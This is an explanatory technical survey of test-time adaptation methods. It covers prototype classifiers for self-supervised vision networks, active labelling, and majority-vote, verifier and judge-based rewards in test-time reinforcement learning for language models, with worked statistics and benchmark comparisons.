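A network trained only on unlabelled images has no classifier to update. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds one from class prototypes, using 30 labelled images per class. This needs no training and took under two minutes for ImageNet, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it still required 30,000 labels.

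Standard self-updates did little for such networks, which produce less accurate pseudo-labels and less reliable confident predictions. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, Tent lowered the error of a network called DINO from 69.2% to 67.3%, and CoTTA raised it to 71.1%. Han and colleagues' update rule treats two images as similar if the network's top guesses for them agree, ignores doubtful pairs, and keeps the features close to the original ones. It lowered the error to 54.4% with 30 labels per class and to 53.0% with the full labelled set.

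The few-shot version was less reliable with MoCo, a weaker network. Its error fell by 2.7 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 7.0 for the full set, and rose from 42.2% to 43.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

### What six held-back labels can show

MarsTSC keeps three labels per class for validation, which in a two-class problem makes six test cases. Suppose an updated model gets five of them right. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the accuracy at which five or more correct answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the accuracy at which five or fewer would:

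6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025 and 1 − p⁶ = 0.025

The solutions are 35.9% and 99.6%. Even six correct answers out of six leave a range from 54% to 100%, and a model would need 36 in a row to raise the lower end to 90%.

Only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to show whether an update improved the model. If the update made no real difference, each such case would be equally likely to favour either version. Five such cases would all favour the same version 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, six labels can therefore support an update only if the old model got all six wrong and the new one got all six right.

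Reusing the labels to choose among candidate updates makes them even weaker evidence of accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has a 23% chance of getting at least five out of six labeled examples right. With ten such candidates whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one scores that well is 93%.

Six test labels can still reveal a severe drop in accuracy. A model whose accuracy has dropped to 20% would get five or more right only about once in 600 tries. But training on all six labels per class instead of three would cut the standard error of the boundary in the worked example from 0.41 to 0.29. If updates are easy to undo, it makes sense to train on most of the labels and keep one or two per class to check for a severe drop. If the decision to keep an update depends on measured accuracy, the operator needs at least dozens of test labels. These must come from the model's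 current conditions, since even a large test set from before a shift doesn't measure performance after it.

### Asking for labels during use

The obvious way to get such labels is to ask for them as the data arrive. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, formalised this by letting a model request a limited number of correct labels during use. They show that its error on the new data exceeds the best achievable error by at most

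wA + B √(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ))

Here λ is the original data's share of all labelled data, w is the original data's weight in training, A grows with the distribution shift, and B is a sampling error. With no new labels, the limit is A + B. Setting w equal to λ makes the square root 1 and the limit λA + B, so if 5% of the labelled data are new, the shift term shrinks by 5%. A better choice of w can lower the limit further. These are worst-case limits, so lowering them doesn't guarantee that the actual error falls.

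Experiments have found improvements from very few labels. In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Ding (2025) introduce EATTA, which uses at most one label per batch. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) also choose which batches to label. The table gives error rates on ImageNet-C from the WISE-ATTA comparison, with batches of 64 images. ETA is a variant of Tent that updates on only selected samples and uses no labels.

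| Method | Labels per batch | One continuous stream | Reset at each new corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Wang and Ding report a slightly lower error of 53.8% for EATTA on the continuous stream. With either figure, labels help most when errors can accumulate. With resets, the best labelled method beats ETA by only 0.4 points. ETA with resets also beats WISE-ATTA without resets, but the resets must happen when conditions change, and an operator rarely knows exactly when that is.

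A label can also be wasted if the model overfits to it. In Wang and Ding's tests, a simple baseline that used one label per batch had an error of 60.6%, worse than ETA with no labels. They found that the model overfits because the labelled image affects the weights much more than the confident unlabelled ones do. EATTA rebalances their influence.

The methods also differ in which image they choose to label. Gui and colleagues choose among the most uncertain images. Wang and Ding object that a model can't learn much from a very hard image in a single small update, and they pick the image whose prediction changes most when they add slight noise to its features. Huzaifa and colleagues compare the model with a slowly averaged copy of itself and pick the image on which the two differ most.

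Huzaifa and colleagues got much of the benefit from one label in every five batches, or one image in 320. On ImageNet-R, this lowered their method's error from 58.0% to 53.9%, and labelling 60% of the batches worked almost as well as labelling all of them. Their method requests a label when a batch contains more confident predictions than recent batches did, and it requests more of its labels early in the stream. The benefit drops sharply if the labels arrive late.

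Images chosen in these ways are unusual by design, so the model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on the whole stream. An operator who also wants to measure accuracy on the whole stream has to label some randomly chosen images and score the model on them before using them for training.

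## Using the model's own majority vote as a label

When no labels are available, a language model can use the majority vote among its own answers as the label. This works best when answers are short and easy to compare, as in competition mathematics, where researchers have done most of the testing.

### One round of training

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this idea into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, without showing it a correct one. Each round has four steps:

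1. Sample. The model answers a question 64 times, with enough randomness for the responses to differ.
2. Vote. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Reward. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update. The program picks 32 of the responses and adjusts the weights so that rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.

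The next round starts from the updated weights, so the updates persist. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 80 passes through AIME 2024, which has 30.

They used a standard algorithm called GRPO to decide how much to raise or lower the probability of each response. It scores a response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight responses give the answer 12, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each response with the answer 12 then gets a score of +0.77, and each of the others gets −1.29. If all eight agree, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

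Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The table shows accuracy before and after this training for three of their models. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
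| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others, so the model was not just memorising answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true answers as labels. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes.

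Some of the gain may come from the smaller model learning to stop and state an answer, rather than getting better at mathematics. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. After training on each level separately, it solved 71.2% and 39.2%, and its responses to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 600. The model could probably solve many of the easy problems before training.

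### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits the vote's error into two parts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability ρ. With unlimited samples, the winning answer, called the population majority, would be correct if ρ is above one half and wrong if it is below. A real vote uses only m samples, so its winner can differ from the population majority by chance.

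Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled winner differs from it. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V)

When the population majority is right, the vote is wrong only if the sample is unrepresentative, so U = V. When the population majority is wrong, the vote is right only if the sample is unrepresentative, so U = 1 − V.

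Now let g be the distance between ρ and one half. The sampled winner can differ from the population majority only if the share of correct answers in the sample misses ρ by at least g. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value, gives

V ≤ exp(−2mg²)

With 65 samples and ρ = 0.6, g is 0.1 and the bound on the probability of a wrong vote is 27%. The exact probability is about 5%, so the bound is loose. The table gives the exact probability for other cases.

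| Correct-answer rate | 9 samples | 65 samples | 129 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 55% | 38% | 21% | 13% |
| 45% | 62% | 79% | 87% |
| 40% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be correct in the top two rows and more likely to be wrong in the bottom two. As the number of samples grows, the vote's error rate over a whole set of questions approaches α, the share of questions with a wrong population majority. More samples remove sampling variation but don't change α.

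Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. The vote's reliability depends on the correct answer's expected lead over its strongest rival, θ. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that with M possible answers and m votes, the vote is wrong with probability at most (M − 1) exp(−mθ²/2). *Debate or Vote* (2025) notes that when the correct answer has more than half the votes, its margin above one half is a conservative estimate of this lead, because every rival must have less than half.

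An operator can estimate α by having a person check the majority answer on randomly chosen questions. If 10 of 50 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for α is 10% to 34%. The operator can't calculate α from the model's samples alone, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a right one.

### Softening updates from close votes

Wang and colleagues designed a training method, PC-Dr.DPO, to reduce the harm from sampling variation. It pairs a response that has the chosen answer with one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. When a vote is close, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks that way, which keeps the update small. The formula is

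weight ∝ ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

where ν is the model's current preference for the winning response, between 0 and 1, and κ is the leading answer's share of the vote.

Suppose one question yields two pairs, with ν = 0.8 and ν = 0.4. The limit on the update's size is proportional to the weighted average of 1 − ν. That average is 0.36 when the leading answer has 90% of the vote and 0.26 when it has 20%. The method therefore lowers the limit by only about a quarter when the vote is very weak, so the model still trains on weak votes.

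The method also stores a question's responses the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. Without this cache, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. The cache helps when the unanimous answer was correct, but it can also preserve a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other vote-based or confidence-based methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two in which every method collapsed. PC-Dr.DPO's clearest advantage was on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. A small Qwen model initially scored 39.5% on these questions, compared with 10.9% after TTRL and 45.3% after PC-Dr.DPO.

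### How training hardens a majority

The split between B and V describes a single vote. Training then changes the model that supplies the next vote. *Co-RL* (2026) models this for one question with two answers, where p is the probability of the correct answer and K is the number of samples:

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p)

Here η is the learning rate, and G(p) is the average push that GRPO gives towards the correct answer. With K = 3, the only votes that produce a push are two-to-one splits, and the equation becomes

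dp/dt = √2 η p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive above one half and negative below it, so a question that starts at 55% moves towards 100%, and one that starts at 45% moves towards zero. *Co-RL* proves that the direction is the same for any odd K. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that, with more than two possible answers, training on the majority reward drives the most likely answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

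The equation also suggests why a mistake is hard to undo. When p is near zero, the factor p² makes each update change p very little, and the model rarely produces a correct response that training could reward.

Wang and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the leading answer's share of the vote rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A rising share during training doesn't show that the model is improving, because repeated training on votes raises the share for right and wrong answers alike. A large share is normally a good sign, though. In a model that *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined after training, the probability that the majority was right rose almost linearly with its vote count.

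The equation treats each question separately, but all questions share one set of weights, so training on one problem can correct a wrong majority on another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested this with 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training set. The original model had a wrong majority on 66. After 20 training steps on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. Such transfer would help explain how a model can become more accurate than its own initial majority votes.

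### Individual problems behind a rising average

Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 30 correctly 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is 55.5%. If training pushes its accuracy on each question to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, the average rises to 70%, but the model now gets the other 30 wrong every time. An operator who looks only at the average sees a gain of 14.5 points and misses the loss on those 30 questions.

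In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by comparing each problem's accuracy at the first three checkpoints of TTRL training with its accuracy at the last five. A problem counted as degraded if it started at 50% or higher and lost more than 20 percentage points, and as learned if it started below 15% and ended at 50% or higher. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned.

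The definitions exaggerate that ratio. Going from 30% to 90% on a problem is a real gain, but the problem doesn't count as learned because it started too high. Lin and colleagues put it in a group called "marginal stable", which they describe as showing no significant change. The 0.7% therefore leaves out much of what training can improve.

Damage varied widely between models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was reliably right on 74.4% of the problems from the start, so most of its votes reinforced correct answers. On AIME 2025, Llama-3.2-3B got almost everything wrong, so it had few correct answers to lose. Lin and colleagues found the worst damage between these extremes, where a model often produces the right answer but is also prone to a particular wrong one.

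The figure for Llama-3.2-3B is hard to reconcile with the model's average accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% during the same training. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 percentage points on average, so it could be at most 37% afterwards. Even with generous assumptions about every other group, overall accuracy would then be only about 31%. The per-problem figures and the average must therefore come from different responses or different scoring.

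Wang and colleagues also followed Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 and found much less damage. After vote-based training, the model still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority votes had got right. Both studies found that training makes the model lose some correct answers even as the average improves, but they differ greatly in how many.

### The flip rate as a warning

Lin and colleagues call the period in which a correct answer can still win some votes the extinction window. To detect it without labels, they use the flip rate, which is the fraction of recent training steps in which a question's majority answer changed:

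flip rate = (number of changes in the last W steps) / W

They set W to 5. If the majority answers at six successive steps are 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer changes three times out of a possible five, so the flip rate is 0.6. If 15 then wins five more times in a row, the flip rate falls to zero.

A high flip rate means that two or more answers are competing. If the rate falls, one answer is taking over, and the others will become harder to recover for the reasons given above. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the flip rate usually fell before average accuracy did, which could give an operator time to act.

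A falling flip rate shows that a choice is becoming permanent, but not whether the choice is right, because the rate also falls when the correct answer takes over. Lin and colleagues examined problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none by the final third. But that share was bound to fall because they selected the problems for ending badly, so the result doesn't show how often a falling flip rate is harmless.

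Their system, TTRL-Guard, adds three safeguards:

- Smaller updates for unstable questions. The system multiplies a question's contribution to training by 1 − 0.5 × (flip rate). It cuts the contribution further if one answer has a large share of the vote despite recent flips, or if no rival has ever challenged the leading answer.
- A small reward for strong minorities. While the flip rate is above 0.3, any answer with at least 8 of the 32 votes earns a little reward, even if it loses. This keeps a correct minority alive, but it rewards popular wrong answers too.
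- Skipped updates after a contest ends. If a question once had a high flip rate and one answer now averages more than half the votes, the system skips its update with a probability of 70%. It skips at most a quarter of the questions at each step.

The table shows average accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | No updates | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
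| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded problems from 53.8% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 13.8% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. It increased the time per training step by 3.8% for the Llama model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced that time by 29.3%, because skipped updates need less computation.

Lin and colleagues warn that settings chosen on one dataset may work poorly on another. This is a serious limitation for an operator without labels, who can't directly tell whether a flip-rate threshold of 0.3 suits a new task. They also expect little benefit when a model starts out almost always right or almost always wrong, and recommend the method for starting accuracies of roughly 30% to 70%.

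### Why penalties can help when most labels are wrong

TTRL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct at first. Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of its rewards were correct at that point. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of responses. Most wrong responses therefore differed from the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0.

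That 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten responses contain two 3s, one 7 and seven other wrong answers. The pseudo-label is 3. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but GRPO pushes each 3 up by 2 and every other response down by 0.5. The upward and downward pushes always balance, so half of the total push goes towards 3, which is wrong.

*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalties for responses that disagree with the pseudo-label but replaces the rewards for those that agree. The starting point was a finding that about 85% of the pseudo-labels from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were wrong on AIME 2026. Even when the pseudo-label was wrong, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with it were wrong too, so penalizing them was usually correct.

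For responses that agree with the pseudo-label, TTPO trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities word by word. The teacher is the original model with the pseudo-label in its prompt and its "thinking" mode switched on, so it reasons at length before answering. The student is the model being trained, with thinking switched off. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the response already contained that answer, and the student can still learn the teacher's more careful style of reasoning.

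After training on the unlabelled test questions, average accuracy on three competition benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | No updates | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0% | 40.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 63.0% | 65.3% |

When the two treatments were swapped, with GRPO rewarding agreement and the teacher used for disagreeing responses, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.2% on AIME 2026. This was slightly below the 37.8% it scored with no training and well below the 48.9% it reached with the original arrangement.

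Showing the teacher the pseudo-label may help little. In a test that used separate training questions, accuracy on AIME 2026 was 46.5% when the teacher saw the pseudo-label and 45.8% when it saw no answer. Most of the improvement in that test came from the other parts of the method. The published scores are also the best from several checkpoints, and an operator without labels wouldn't know which one to keep.

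At first sight, TTPO's success conflicts with the damage that Lin and colleagues describe. The difference lies in how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the leading answer is wrong and has a share a of the responses, while the correct answer has a share r. The fraction of disagreeing responses that deserve a penalty is

1 − r/(1 − a)

Suppose the leading answer is wrong. If it has 17% of the votes and the correct answer has 5%, 94% of the penalties fall on incorrect responses. If it has 50% and the correct answer has 40%, only 20% do, and the rest fall on correct responses. If there are only two possible answers, all the penalties fall on correct responses. Very hard problems with many possible answers tend to resemble the first case, and problems with one tempting mistake tend to resemble the second. A single benchmark can contain both kinds of problem, and its average can rise while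 results on the second kind get worse.

### Other ways to reach a consensus

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a plain majority vote discards information about the losing answers, one of which may be correct. *RESTRAIN* can give credit to any answer in the sample, so a correct minority answer still has some influence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the vote meets a strict standard, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Co-RL* has models learn from each other's votes, which helps only if they make different mistakes.

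A simple majority vote can give more accurate rewards than a more elaborate rule. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, compared with 23.3% when the label was the answer with the highest total confidence.

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) combines confidence with the similarity of the reasoning. It links responses that give the same answer, more strongly if the texts are alike and the model was confident in both. An iterative procedure then finds the group whose members support one another most. If all links are equally strong, the largest group wins, as in an ordinary vote.

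Without confidence, a correct group of n responses can beat a larger wrong group of m only if

c > c′ (m − 1)/(n − 1)

where c and c′ are the average strengths of the links within the correct group and the wrong one. For 8 correct responses to beat 24 wrong ones, their links would have to be 3.3 times as strong. With Mehrish and Vascon's settings, text similarity can make one link at most about 1.8 times as strong as another, so similarity alone could never overturn that vote. Confidence can, because it multiplies the strength of the links. But if the model is more confident in its wrong answers, the same multiplication helps the wrong group.

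Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.4 for the majority vote. It did best on harder problems where the responses disagreed. It beat the vote by 7.5 points in one case but did 4.6 points worse in another, Qwen3-8B on GPQA. Changing the consensus rule therefore makes a modest difference on average, and no such rule can reliably correct a mistake the model makes consistently and confidently. Correcting such a mistake requires independent evidence, such as the code checks that T³RL adds to the vote in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

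## Checking labels with tools and trained judges

T³RL samples 64 solutions to each question, as TTRL does, but gives more votes to the solutions it verifies. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and one solution, then writes a short Python program to work out the answer. It is prompted not to assume that the solution is right and to compute the answer from the question itself where it can. An interpreter runs the program, and the solution counts as verified if the output matches its final answer.

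If v_i is 1 for a verified solution and 0 for any other, solution i gets

w_i = 1 + (ω − 1) v_i

votes, where ω is a fixed weight. The pseudo-label is the answer a with the largest total:

label = argmax_a Σ_i w_i · 1[a_i = a]

The last factor is 1 if solution i gives the answer a and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose nine solutions give the answer 15 and fail the check, while five give 12 and pass it. 15 wins an ordinary vote. With ω = 5, the answer 12 wins by 25 votes to 9, and training rewards the five solutions that gave it. But if the verifier also passes five of the nine wrong solutions, 15 wins by 29 to 25.

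More generally, let r be the correct answer's share of the solutions and a the share of its strongest wrong rival. If the verifier passes correct solutions with probability t and the rival's with probability f, the correct answer wins on average when

r [1 + (ω − 1)t] > a [1 + (ω − 1)f]

With t = 0.6, f = 0.2 and ω = 5, the correct answer can win with just over half as many solutions as the wrong answer. If t = f, the weights cancel and the more common answer wins. The verifier's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether it catches the wrong answer the model gives most often.

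*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compares T³RL with TTRL on five small models and three benchmarks. The table shows results for three of the models, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | TTRL | 36.4% ± 1.9 | 71.7% ± 3.0 | 88.4% ± 1.4 |
| | T³RL | 40.0% ± 1.6 | 74.2% ± 2.8 | 89.5% ± 1.4 |
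| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | TTRL | 15.8% ± 2.1 | 48.9% ± 1.6 | 73.0% ± 3.8 |
| | T³RL | 20.8% ± 1.6 | 50.9% ± 2.7 | 74.6% ± 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TTRL | 13.3% ± 3.8 | 31.3% ± 4.0 | 61.6% ± 5.1 |
| | T³RL | 17.1% ± 1.2 | 34.2% ± 2.7 | 63.3% ± 3.3 |

T³RL did better in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points and by 2.3 on average. Many of these gains are no larger than the spread, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single result. Qwen-3-4B's 3.6-point gain on AIME amounts to about one more problem out of 30.

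Running the code accounted for about half of the largest gain. When the verifier judged solutions without running code, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3% on AIME, midway between TTRL and full T³RL. The verifier could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so the gain did not simply come from a verifier that was better at mathematics. It judged solutions correctly about 73% to 75% of the time. With a verifier that unreliable, giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every unverified one.

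The method helped far more on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and Z3, a standard solver, tested them. If the translation is right, the solver can check such a puzzle completely. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL.

### Training only on solutions that a verifier rates highly

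A verifier can also be a model trained to score solutions. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) describes VDS-TTT, which uses a small model trained to score mathematical reasoning. For each question, VDS-TTT samples up to 16 solutions and trains on the highest-scoring one if its score is at least 0.99, or 0.9 on hard competition problems. Otherwise it skips the question.

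The label doesn't depend on how often an answer appears, so a correct answer that appears once in 16 samples can be chosen, but so can a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. If each wrong solution had a 2% chance of passing the threshold, the chance of at least one false label would be 4% with two wrong solutions and 28% with 16. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a weak verifier may pick a confidently wrong answer from a larger set.

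On competition problems from 1983 to 2024, Llama-3.2-3B scored 14.5% without help. Letting the verifier pick the best of 16 solutions raised this to 22.9%, and VDS-TTT reached 27.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting answers, which doesn't require changing the model's weights.

With Llama-3.1-8B, VDS-TTT scored higher than TTRL on AMC (38.5% against 32.5%) but lower on MATH-500 (54.2% against 61.8%). Moradi and colleagues also report a lead for VDS-TTT on AIME 2024 (10.0% against 3.3%), but Zuo and colleagues' own figure for TTRL is 10.0%, which would make the two methods equal.

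### A judge for open-ended image questions

A short program can't tell whether a photograph shows a hummingbird. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained a judge to do so and compared it with TTRV, a version of test-time reinforcement learning that rewards each answer according to its share of the votes. On one photograph, the model answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird", the correct answer, in four. After TTRV, it answered "bird" in all 32.

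The judge receives the image, the question and a proposed answer x, and predicts whether a "yes" or a "no" should follow. The reward combines its odds of "yes" with the answer's vote share f(x):

reward(x) ∝ [P(yes) / P(no)] × f(x)^w

The weight w was 1 for object recognition, so "hummingbird" earns more than "bird" if the judge's odds for "hummingbird" are more than 5.25 (21/4) times its odds for "bird".

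The judge uses the same frozen network as the model it checks, plus a small set of added weights. Its independent evidence comes from labels on other data. For object recognition, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used 32,000 labelled ImageNet photographs from 800 classes. They had the original model name the object in each photograph, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the judge on those marks, so it learned which mistakes this model tends to make. They then froze the judge and adapted the model on 500 unlabelled images from each new source.

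The table shows accuracy on separate test images, without the judge's help at that stage.

| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: no updates | TTRV | Judge | InternVL3.5-8B: no updates | TTRV | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs | 26.2% | 16.2% | 36.9% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| Art and other renditions | 40.4% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 37.2% |
| New photographs | 44.6% | 35.2% | 52.9% | 30.5% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
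| Sketches | 46.5% | 39.3% | 55.1% | 34.4% | 26.5% | 39.1% |
| Clip art | 74.3% | 71.2% | 83.4% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 69.7% |
| Paintings | 67.3% | 68.5% | 78.0% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 67.0% |

Voting made Qwen less accurate than it was without updates on five of the six image sets, all but paintings, and made InternVL less accurate on all six. The judge raised accuracy in all twelve cases. Some of the drop in accuracy from voting came from less specific answers, because the scoring counts "bird" as wrong for a hummingbird. But the loss was hard to reverse. On the hard photographs, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among Qwen's 32 samples fell from 61.5% to 36.6%.

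Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested whether the judge's verdicts caused the improvement by shuffling its scores among the answers to each question. Accuracy on sketches, measured by a vote over 32 samples, fell from 55.4% to 35.2%, below the unadapted model's 45.8%. Updating a model on a judge's scores can therefore make it less accurate if those scores are unrelated to correctness.

The judge also helped without any training of the main model. When it chose among the unadapted Qwen's 32 answers, average recognition accuracy rose from 49.4% to 61.0%, the same as the adapted model achieved by voting. For recognition, the main benefit of adaptation was therefore not having to run the judge later. On questions about charts, tables and book covers, adaptation often improved accuracy more than the judge's selection did. For book covers, the unadapted model's 32 answers included a correct one for only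 64.6% of questions, but the adapted model got 74.3% right.

TTRV used no labels, so part of the judge's advantage over TTRV comes from using labels. Training Qwen directly on the labelled source data raised accuracy on renditions from 40.4% to 50.3%, about halfway to the judge's result. The judge beat direct training on five of the six tasks in this comparison. Each result comes from one training run.

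### Correcting rewards with a few labelled questions

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. It trains a language model to write a short justification and score a solution from 0 to 9. The training uses as few as 30 labelled questions, which in some tests come from a later edition of the same competition as the test questions. It gives extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular correct ones, because there the judge has to disagree with the vote.

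During adaptation, the frozen judge scores a solution that reaches the most popular answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. If it is lower, TRUER checks the second most popular answer the same way. If that answer fails too, TRUER gives no reward, so the question doesn't push the model towards any answer.

Shen and colleagues applied several rules to the same 92,160 solutions, which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced while training on MATH-500 questions. An active group is one visit to a question where the solutions still receive different rewards, so the model can learn from them.

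| Rule | Wrong solutions rewarded | Correct solutions rewarded | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4,012 | 56,596 | 2,557 |
| Majority vote, skipping leads under 10 | 1,014 | 53,143 | 1,714 |
| TRUER | 1,081 | 55,400 | 2,105 |

TRUER cut false rewards by 73% while keeping almost all the correct ones. Skipping close votes cut false rewards by 75% without using any labels, but it lost more correct rewards and left less to learn from. TRUER also worked mostly by rejecting labels. It turned 357 wrong labels into abstentions and only 48 into correct labels. It accepted the second answer in 73 cases, and 25 of those answers were wrong.

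TRUER was more accurate than TTRL in all nine combinations of model, judge and benchmark. The gain was 0.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and 10.8 for Llama-3.1-8B on AMC, where the judge had trained only on MATH-500 questions. Shen and colleagues also trained TTRL for longer, until it had used about as much computing time as TRUER's adaptation. With Qwen3-1.7B on AMC, this cut TRUER's lead from 3.3 points to 0.2, while the lead for Llama grew to 12.7. For some models, then, running TTRL for longer could give nearly the same improvement, and the comparison leaves out the computing time needed to train TRUER's judge.

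### Checks that share the model's mistakes

Adding a verifier doesn't guarantee a better label. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers that a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

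gain = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f] − p

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct (p) and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones (t). If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones (f), accuracy is 22 points higher among the accepted answers than among all answers. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is 3 points. If f equals t, there is no gain.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models from a different family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that verifiers for medical image questions were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though the prompt hid where it came from.

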